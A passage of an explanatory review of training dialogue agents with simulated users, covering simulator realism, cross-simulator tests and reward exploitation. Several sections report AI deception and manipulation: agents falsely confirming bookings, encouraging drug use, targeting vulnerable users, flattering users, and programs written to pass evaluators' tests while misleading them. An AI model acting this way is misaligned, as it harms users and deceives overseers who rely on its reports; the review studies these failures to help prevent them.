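An agent's success with the simulator it was trained on barely correlates with how people ranked it (rank correlation −0.09). Its average success with the other five simulators correlates much more strongly (0.83). Six agents are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the agent that did best with unfamiliar simulators also did best with people, despite having the second-lowest score with its own simulator. More recent work also tests agents with simulators they weren't trained on. Phan and colleagues used nine, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found that this kind of test reproduced a gap seen with people.

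### When simulators share an error

The full results from Shi and colleagues also show that an agent's measured success depends heavily on which simulators the developer tests it with. The agent trained with the learned simulator that used template sentences succeeded in 97.5% and 84.0% of conversations with the other two learned simulators. It succeeded in only 23.0% to 35.5% with the three rule-based ones, so a developer who had tested it only with other learned simulators would have seen little wrong.

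Shi and colleagues trace the weakness to the learned customers' limited range of behavior. For example, the rule-based customers had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer. The learned customers had no such rule, so agents trained with them got less practice at answering that question. This is overfitting rather than an exploit, but testing agents only on similar simulators can miss either problem.

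Today's role-playing simulators may all belong to one family in this sense. Different companies built them, but trained them on largely similar text and then trained them to be helpful. The Sim2Real study found that its 31 models differed from people in broadly similar ways, including tending to be too cooperative. Suppose 60% of real customers would accept a certain offer, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 both accept it 95% of the time. An agent that learned to rely on that offer while training against DeepSeek-V3.2 would do just as well with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so testing it with GPT-4.1 would not reveal the problem.

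The low-temperature agent's decline with GPT-4.1 therefore shows only what it had learned that was specific to DeepSeek-V3.2 or to the low temperature. The high-temperature agent's scores held steady, but it may also have relied on habits that both models share and people lack.

Using more simulators helps only to the extent that their errors differ. For an agent trained against a language model, a rule-based customer that withholds details or gives up after three questions may be a better check than a second language model, even if it sounds less human. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The developer can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as they did with simulators.

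## When the simulated person also supplies the reward

Developers sometimes use the simulated person's approval as the reward, for example when there is no database record of the outcome to check. The agent can then earn reward by changing what the person believes or feels, whether or not the change helps them.

Suppose a simulated traveller asks to change a flight while the airline's booking system is down. The traveller rates the agent 3 out of 10 if it admits the system is down and 9 if it falsely claims to have changed the flight. A database check would score both replies 0, so the agent would learn nothing from a GRPO group of eight such conversations. If the rating is the reward, one false claim alongside seven honest replies gets the highest score in the group, and the update makes the lie more likely.

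The agent could also persuade the traveller that the original flight is better, praise their patience, or keep asking for details until the conversation ends, all without intending to deceive.

### An agent trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on this kind of reward. They used a language model to write about 128,000 opening situations in four environments:

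| Environment | Situation | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, asks for support | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A user wants a booking, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if there had been no error |
| Action advice | A user is unsure about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
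| Political questions | A user asks for an opinion in words that reveal their own | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In most environments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, took the user's perspective and rated each of the agent's replies from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it put 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 3, the reward was 6. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for the ratings in action advice because Llama's weren't realistic enough. They used another prompt to estimate how likely the user was to take the risky action, and the conversation continued accordingly. Users who took the action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

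The agent was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, much like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that companies collect. In each round, the agent held a new set of conversations. The researchers marked the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad, so 160 conversations yielded ten examples of each. KTO then made the good replies more probable and the bad ones less probable, and the next round began with the updated agent.

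The original model had been through safety training and rarely gave harmful replies, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The trained agent told an anxious chef that taking a small dose of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't make much difference. When a restaurant's reservation system was down, it congratulated the user on getting a table, though it had not booked one.

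The agent found these replies by random sampling alone, although they often went directly against its safety training. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at detecting small differences between acceptable replies. A slightly more encouraging reply earns a slightly higher rating, and the next round of training builds on that reply. Training also made larger models harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. Experiments with conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no more harm than those with one or two.

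### Singling out vulnerable users

At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. That is implausible for therapy talk, where many people would value being told a hard truth, so the researchers split those users into two groups. Notes about each user, standing in for a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, described some as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The researchers also used a different rating prompt for each group, so that harmful encouragement would please only the vulnerable users.

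Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the rest appropriately. To illustrate this, the researchers gave the trained agent two almost identical descriptions of a chef who kept shouting at his staff and wife, one in which he was independent and one in which he was gullible. The agent praised the independent chef for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

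A little arithmetic explains why such a small minority can matter. Let *p* be the share of vulnerable people among users about whom the agent has the same information. If a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by *g* points and lowers anyone else's by *l*, it increases the average rating only when

p · g > (1 − p) · l.

If the agent can't tell users apart, *p* is 0.02 and the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the notes separate the groups perfectly, *p* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and any gain is enough.

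An agent can learn to target vulnerable users from a cue that has nothing to do with vulnerability. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. In another version of the experiment, both groups started with identical messages, and the agent could only tell them apart by their next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. The version of the paper published in 2025 therefore adds that targeting depends partly on how easily an agent can identify vulnerable users.

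Standard tests can easily miss behaviour like this. The researchers ran two benchmarks for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The agent trained with simulated users, 2% of them vulnerable, scored about the same as the original model, probably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

Reading the agent's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a trained agent to write out its reasoning first, it almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, and it rarely stated an openly harmful motive.

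### Two attempts to prevent it

The researchers first tried continuing safety training alongside the training on ratings. They mixed in examples of harmless and harmful answers from existing datasets, but this had little effect, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. With this added training, the therapy agent scored better than the original model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks but still encouraged harmful habits, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have thought it safer.

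The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before the agent could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the agent from claiming false successes, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The agent agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking tool had failed. The filter let many of these replies through, even though it had been instructed that users couldn't see such errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Someone who decides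 not to go may never learn of the error, whereas a user given a false confirmation would find out at the cinema.

Filtering also failed in therapy talk and political questions, but in a different way. The filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained looked largely harmless, but the agent still learned to give harmful replies from these borderline examples. If mildly indulgent replies consistently receive higher rewards than stricter ones, training can make the agent more indulgent than any reply it was allowed to learn from.

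### Which tricks would work on people

Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that determined what would please the simulated users. Their experiments are good evidence that agents can learn through training to exploit a weakness in a simulated person, but they don't measure how many real people share that weakness. The researchers concede that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably turn out well. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of people would respond like the simulated users. Some people want validation, many give a rating before the consequences are clear, and people can't judge errors they don't see. The researchers didn't test the agents on real users, because repeated deployment would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems.

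Asking people to rate the same conversation as the simulator would help classify a trick. If they rate it much lower than the simulator did, the agent has found an exploit. If they also rate it highly, researchers can tell them what actually happened and ask them to rate it again. A large drop in their rating indicates manipulation.

By this test, the false booking confirmation would probably count as manipulation, since a real customer couldn't see the error either. Talking someone out of a booking would probably work on people who already had doubts, as the simulated users often did. Encouraging heroin use would presumably appal most people, but a few who were looking for permission might approve. Targeting users who like red would be useless, because that link existed only in the simulation.

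An equation separates the two problems. Let W(π) be how well a policy actually serves people, measured on the same scale as their ratings, and let m(π) be the amount by which people overrate it. Then J_real(π) = W(π) + m(π), and the reward in training is

J_sim(π) = W(π) + m(π) + e(π).

As before, e(π) is the simulator's error. The optimizer's curse applies to the sum m(π) + e(π), since training favours policies for which either term is large. Making the simulator more faithful reduces e(π) but does not change m(π).

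Here is an invented example with three replies to the traveller whose flight the agent couldn't change:

| Reply | Rating from a flawed simulator | Immediate rating from real people | How well it serves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure and gives the airline's phone number | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Uses an odd phrase that the simulator overrates | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Falsely confirms the change | 8 | 8 | 1 |

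Training with the flawed simulator favours the odd phrase, and the developer notices the problem as soon as real ratings come in. If the developer then builds a perfect simulator, training favours the false confirmation. Ratings rise from 2 to 8, but customers are worse off than before. Making the simulator realistic removes the exploit, but it also removes the low ratings from which the developer could have seen that something was wrong.

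### Answers that misled human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with an automatic stand-in for human judgement and then had people evaluate the answers, a step the simulated study lacked. The models produced answers without holding a conversation, so the results are evidence about the reward rather than about simulated replies.

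In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had observed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

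They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's judgements considerably:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after |
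|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test. Because the evaluators wrote their own tests, what the model had learned from the automatic reward also worked on people.

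The programming reward also imitated the evaluators fairly closely. It correlated with their judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. Because the reward copied how people check programs, the model learned to get past those checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

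The question-answering results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the experiment's code had cut the stories from an average of around 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to about 480. (Carroll also worked on the study of simulated ratings.) By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

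Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas the original set-up had shown no gain. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but their other changes probably mattered too. When they removed the text again and kept those changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

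They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they noted that its set-up also cut off about a third of the problems. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, because people evaluating answers often can't read everything either. The measurements still show that these particular models misled people, but it is uncertain how often ordinary training would produce such models.

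The dispute also suggests that manipulation is more likely when an agent can't earn reward honestly. A model that couldn't read the story couldn't earn reward by being right, and the simulated booking agent couldn't earn it by making a booking. When Chandna and colleagues made honest success possible, the model learned to succeed honestly instead. A developer can look for tasks on which the agent never succeeds honestly and check what it is being rewarded for there. This check wouldn't catch the manipulation in therapy talk, where good advice was always available but earned lower ratings from vulnerable users.

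### Flattery that real users approved of

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

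The update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

A perfect simulation of the users in that trial would have approved of the model too. The cause is less clear, because OpenAI made several changes in the same update and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode does confirm that sycophancy can win approval from real people, at least for a few days. Small minorities also matter at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the audience at 500 million people a week, so a weakness found in one user in a thousand would affect 500,000 people.

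In a later study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Examples included Claude confirming a user's theory of persecution and writing every message in a courtship. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

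In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

These findings are correlations. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues note that some users may want to defer to the chatbot. The researchers also didn't train an agent on the ratings, but their results suggest that such an agent would sometimes get more reward by telling people what to believe or do.

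In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many quickly regretted it. Anthropic says in its summary that people tended to rate a conversation poorly if they appeared to have acted on what the chatbot wrote. So asking for ratings after the consequences are known, which a later section covers, could catch some manipulation. It would work less well in about 50 other cases, in which people had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

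## Defence by making the partner model more like real people

An agent can exploit a partner model only where the model replies differently from people, so an obvious defence is to reduce those differences. As the previous section showed, this doesn't prevent manipulation. The practical questions are how much realism developers can achieve and whether it produces agents that serve people better.

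### Changing only the simulator

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, from May 2026, evaluates user simulators by the performance of agents trained with them. The researchers trained copies of one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to handle open-ended chatbot requests. Each copy was trained with a different simulator, but the algorithm and scoring stayed the same. For the reward, two other language models were given the user's goal and scored the agent's help in each finished conversation from 0 to 10. Each training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

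The four main simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model but took different amounts from real users:

| Training simulator | Opening message | Later replies | Agent's win rate against the untrained agent on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Written by the simulator | Prompted model | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | From a real conversation | Prompted model | 59.9% |
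| Role-play with personas | From a real conversation | Prompted model with a varying temperament | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | From a real conversation | Model fine-tuned on about 269,000 real conversations | 68.4% |

WildBench is a set of 1,024 real conversations that the researchers kept out of training. Each agent writes the next reply in every conversation. Three language models that had no part in the training reward then check the replies against a list of requirements, and the agent that meets more of them wins.

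The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two anonymous agents side by side. After each turn, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. The agent trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained agent (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained agent (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of comparisons with the agent trained with the role-playing simulator.

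On these tasks, training on 100,000 conversations with the most common kind of simulator produced no improvement that people could detect. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped modestly, but participants still preferred the untrained agent about four times in ten.

That advantage can't all come from more realistic replies, because the basic role-playing simulator also made up its opening messages. WildBench better separates the effect of the replies from that of the openings, because both agents compared there had started from real openings. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained with personas. The design of the human study may also have hidden some differences. Each agent often had to continue a conversation that its rival had partly written, so the study measured single replies better than it measured how well an agent steers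 a whole conversation.

Participants often described the agent trained against the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the complete, tidy drafts from the agent trained against the role-play simulator, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points. On WildBench, the gap between the two agents in the share of requirements met was widest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. The gap was not significant in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on how the user replies.

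### Exploitation or narrow training

The researchers also tested each agent with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations, mostly with newer chatbots. The scores below, rescaled to 0–100, come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained agent | Agent trained with basic role-play | Agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
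|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Part of the role-play agent's fall from 88.5 to 72.9 occurs because the fine-tuned simulator is harder to serve. Even the untrained agent loses 7.6 points with it. The rest of the fall could come from an exploit that stopped working, but the top row is evidence against that. If the role-play agent had learned tricks that earn extra reward from its own simulator, it should have scored higher there than the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator. That agent scored just as well, even though it had never trained with the role-playing simulator and so could not have learned its quirks.

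Narrow training fits these results better. The role-play agent learned to serve clear, cooperative users, and part of that skill carried over to the fine-tuned simulator. It beat the untrained agent by 20.0 points with its own simulator and by 12.0 with the fine-tuned one. The agent trained with real openings showed a similar pattern in longer conversations. It fell further behind at later turns with the fine-tuned simulator, while the gap stayed about the same with its own simulator.

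This doesn't rule out exploitation. A score of 88 may be close to the highest these judges ever give, and one agent could reach it by a trick while another does so by good service. Only the comparison with people's replies, described earlier, could show whether an agent had used a trick.

In tests with the more realistic simulator and the two judges, the role-play agent showed a large gain of 12 points, but people preferred it to the untrained agent only half the time. The human study covered only writing, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Another likely reason is that the agents learned what the two judges score highly. Making the simulated replies more realistic does not correct the judges' scoring.

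### Personas, model size and the details that matter

Personas are the easiest way to vary a role-playing simulator. In the study, the researchers prompted the simulated user to be impatient, to type carelessly, or to ask for things the agent couldn't provide. They gave every conversation in a GRPO group the same persona. Otherwise, a conversation with an impatient user would get a lower reward than the others in its group even if the agent's replies were equally good, and training would discourage those replies.

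Personas added little. The agent trained with them won 51.0% of WildBench comparisons with the agent trained with only real opening messages, a lead within the 2.8-point margin of error. Real openings made a clearer difference, because the agent trained with only those won 55.2% of comparisons with the agent trained on basic role-play. The study also drew each persona equally often, and its prompts don't reflect how common impatient or careless people are among real users.

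Using a larger model for the persona simulator didn't help significantly either. Agents trained with newer simulator models of 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained agent 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the original simulator. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user.

Fine-tuned simulators did benefit from size. Agents trained against simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time against the untrained agent. Larger simulators also predicted real messages better. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, fell from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01. Prediction improved most between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but nearly all the improvement in the agents came between 14 and 32 billion. Each size had only one training run,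 so some of that improvement could be chance.

Some kinds of realism seem to matter more than others. The researchers had each simulator write the next user message in real conversations and compared it with what the person wrote. Simulators that were closer to people in meaning, message length and when they ended the conversation generally produced better agents. Similarity in average word length and capitalisation was not related to the agents' quality. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, so their agents rarely encountered a user who leaves.

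The fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so the researchers had to detect repeats and generate new messages. It was also trained on open-ended chats and struggles with the long instructions and lists of software tools that customer-service tasks require.

### MIMESIS, a simulator trained in stages

Phan and colleagues built a simulator that can handle both kinds of conversation. They first showed that ordinary language models are misleading stand-ins for customers. On τ-bench, an agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but it succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. Two small Qwen models made the tasks too hard, lowering success by about 15 points.

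The size of that gap is uncertain. The 63.6% figure is identical to the one in the Sim2Real study, where the agent ran the older GPT-5.2, and Phan and colleagues follow that study's method for comparing simulators with people. If they also reused its human conversations, some of the gap comes from the newer agent.

The simulator MIMESIS comes in versions of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections to predict the user's next message. This made it write more like a user but also stopped it from reasoning before it replied, because the examples contain no thoughts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations that came with people's own reports of their thoughts, which taught it to write a private thought before each message.

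The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 kinds of task, including customer-service conversations meant to teach 13 difficult behaviours. The researchers found these behaviours in the same 2,155 conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements late and refusing to answer a clarifying question. In a third of these training examples the customer had no assigned behaviour, so that the simulator wouldn't become difficult in every conversation. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on four criteria, which made up the reward

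r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e is whether the behaviour appeared, p is whether it came at a suitable point, n is how natural it was, and c is whether the customer stuck to the facts of the case. The weights favour showing the behaviour over consistency. A customer who scores full marks on everything else but contradicts the facts still earns 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward can hide such violations.

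The resulting simulator reproduces the difficulty of real customers better than the alternatives. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and real users in each group. The average difference was 6.9 points with the larger MIMESIS, 13.5 with the best earlier simulator and 18.8 with GPT-5.5. However, MIMESIS's messages are still easy to recognise. A language model could tell its conversations from human ones 88.7% of the time, though this was the lowest rate for any simulator tested.

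Phan and colleagues then froze MIMESIS and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter agent. For comparison, they trained the same model with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents on eight sets of tasks, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulators not used in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10. The untrained model averaged about 18.5, so training with GPT-5.5 still added about 7.6 points.

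The MIMESIS agent outscored the other agent with all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. It led by 4.25 points even with GPT-5.6, a close relative of the other agent's training partner. Averaged over the nine simulators, scores on the FunctionGym tasks rose from 6.3 to 20.5, but scores on customer-service tasks rose only from 14.1 to 15.6. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion tasks, so every agent scored zero on them with that simulator, whatever it wrote.

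A further method raised the mean to 31.09. After each conversation, a separate model read MIMESIS's private thoughts and next messages and wrote a note on how the agent could have improved each reply. Training then gave more weight to the words that the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the note. This gives the agent more detailed feedback than a single score but relies more heavily on the simulator, because the thoughts are only the simulator's guesses about a user.

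Phan and colleagues state that transfer to human users is untested and that simulators from different companies may share biases. Their results are good evidence that MIMESIS trains agents to cope with a wider range of simulators, but the 283-person study is better evidence that more realistic training helps with people.

### Difficult customers and exaggerated traits

Making simulated users less cooperative is a popular remedy, and Phan and colleagues summarise several recent attempts. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), by Shim and colleagues, adds four types of difficult behaviour but ensures that the user still provides everything the task requires. Otherwise, the agent could fail through no fault of its own. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra and colleagues (2026) search automatically for personas that seem human and keep the task solvable, and report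 that training on the resulting conversations makes agents more robust.

Telling a simulated user to be difficult can easily produce a caricature. *RealUserSim* (Zhu et al., 2026) found that hand-written directions lead language models to exaggerate, and that the exaggeration depends on the model.

MIMESIS has the same weakness. In one retail task, the customer doesn't like to share information unless it is necessary. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, playing the same customer, gave the details at once. The smaller MIMESIS model hesitated and then cooperated, which was closest to what the participant did. The larger one kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. An agent trained with such a customer might learn to give up on people who only want to know why it needs their details.

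Making a simulator more realistic can also mean making it less perceptive. In a conversation with someone practising English, a chatbot claimed to have added commas that weren't in its corrections. The real learner thanked the chatbot. When simulating the learner, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all challenged the corrections, while MIMESIS thanked the chatbot as the learner had.

A developer could go further and reward the simulator whenever the agent fails. That would expose the agent's weaknesses, but it would also encourage behaviour that no agent could handle, such as never giving a reservation number. The simulator would need a second reward, for staying plausible, and the developer would have to decide how to weigh difficulty against realism.

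### Calibrating a simulator before training

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on examples of how a user should reply and then froze it, a step they call calibration. They also showed the simulator the correct answer or target text so it could check the agent's work and reject mistakes. As described earlier, calibration turned a loss into a gain on document editing. On mathematics, the agent trained with the calibrated simulator reached 91.5%, compared with 89.3% for the agent trained with the prompted one. That difference is small relative to the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.4 points).

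In the editing task, the agent trained with the prompted simulator generated about 4,000 tokens on average, up from 2,470 before training. The agent trained with the calibrated simulator generated 2,270. This suggests that the prompted simulator failed to discourage long outputs, since a user who accepts bad edits gives an agent little reason to be brief or accurate.

A simulator that is given the answer may reveal it too early. Wang and colleagues observed this in prompted simulators, and they rely on fine-tuning to prevent it. The method can also be only as realistic as its examples, which in this experiment came from a larger language model.

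### When the simulator exploits its own judge

Recordings contain few examples of some situations that developers want simulators to handle, which makes reinforcement learning attractive for simulators too. But a simulator trained this way needs a reward for behaving like a person, and it can exploit whatever supplies that reward, just as a dialogue agent can exploit a simulator.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, from January 2026, shows how badly this can go. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next turn in everyday conversations. A judge model of the same size compared each attempt with what the person had written, awarding up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the same information. Scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 when the model reasoned first. The researchers then measured the probability each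 model assigned to real replies, and asked two people to choose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations.

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies (higher is better) | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
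| Imitation, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The models trained on the judge's score never won against real replies, though a model whose replies were equally good would win half the time. Besides the tricks described earlier, they asked needless questions and filled their long speeches with side issues. The scoring rule rewarded this, because a reply that includes everything the person said can add much more without losing points. A simulated customer with the same habit would volunteer details that real customers leave out, so an agent would have little need to ask for them.

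The researchers also considered rewarding a human style, but even the strongest judge they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, gave style scores that correlated only weakly with people's (0.35). They rewarded only the two qualities that a judge could score more reliably, and the models' style collapsed.

Their remedy was to drop the judge and train the model to make the real replies more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning does this directly. With reasoning it is harder, because nobody recorded what the speakers were thinking. The researchers let the model write some reasoning *z* and then measured how probable it considered the real reply *u* after the conversation *h*. They used the inequality

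log p(u | h) ≥ E_z[ log p(u | h, z) ].

The training objective is an average over the reasoning that the model might write, and increasing it raises a lower bound on the quantity the researchers want to increase. Reasoning earns reward only if it helps predict what the person said. In one conversation about a sick child, the model trained this way replied as a parent who would call the doctor and stay at home, whereas the model without reasoning suggested taking the child to the doctor.

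This objective leaves no judge to fool. For real replies to a given history and message, the average log-probability that a simulator assigns is

E[ log p_sim(u | h, a) ] = −H(p_real) − KL(p_real ‖ p_sim).

The average log-probability that a simulator assigns to real people's replies equals −H(p_real) − KL(p_real ‖ p_sim). The entropy H(p_real) measures how unpredictable people's replies are, and the simulator can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the simulator produces each reply exactly as often as people do. Long speeches and reassurance can't raise the average unless people really talk that way. A simulator can still memorise its training examples, so developers have to measure the average on conversations it hasn't seen.

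Another response is to train a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish real replies from simulated ones, and reward the simulator when the discriminator classifies its replies as real. Keizer and colleagues used this approach in *Adversarial Learning of Neural User Simulators for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2023). The simulator's adversary in the title is the discriminator rather than the agent. They wanted a simulator that was both realistic and more varied than one trained only to imitate. In cross-simulator tests, agents trained with it succeeded more often than agents trained with an imitation model.

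A discriminator learns from real utterances what makes a reply human, so nobody has to write the criteria down. The developer can also keep training it to detect tricks that once fooled it. Between updates, however, it is still imperfect, and a simulator might earn high scores by repeating a few safe replies. Wang and colleagues mention using a discriminator's output as a reward in their conclusion, but the method they describe uses only imitation.

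MIMESIS is exposed to the same risk, because GPT-5.5 judged it during reinforcement learning and the training used no KL penalty. At first, the larger version announced its assigned behaviour in 41% of attempts, for example by saying that it would now act as a frustrated customer. Phan and colleagues halved the reward for such replies, and these announcements largely disappeared within 50 training steps. They could correct this flaw because they knew what to look for. GPT-5.5 also judged some of the tests behind MIMESIS's narrow overall lead over Claude Opus 5, 65.7 to 64.9, so part of that lead may reflect the judge's preferences. MIMESIS's match with real customers' success rates is stronger evidence, because the τ-bench scores come from a database check.

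Imitation avoids the judge, but it doesn't guarantee a simulator that is safe to train against. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), so guaranteeing an average distance of 0.05 between simulated and real replies would take an average KL divergence of no more than 0.005 for a whole reply. A log-probability score can't confirm that the divergence is this low, because it combines the simulator's error with people's unpredictability, and the developer doesn't know how large either is. The score also covers only the kinds of conversation in the recorded data, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that an agent in training can steer even a fine-tuned simulator into other kinds.

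## Defence by limiting how far the agent can push the model

A partner model that gets people wrong may still be safe to train against if the agent has limited room to find and exploit the model's errors. Several methods therefore restrict the agent and leave the model unchanged. Some of them discourage whatever the agent rarely did before training, so they limit manipulation and honest improvements as well as exploits.

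Most of these methods come from other areas of reinforcement learning, and the evidence from dialogue is thin:

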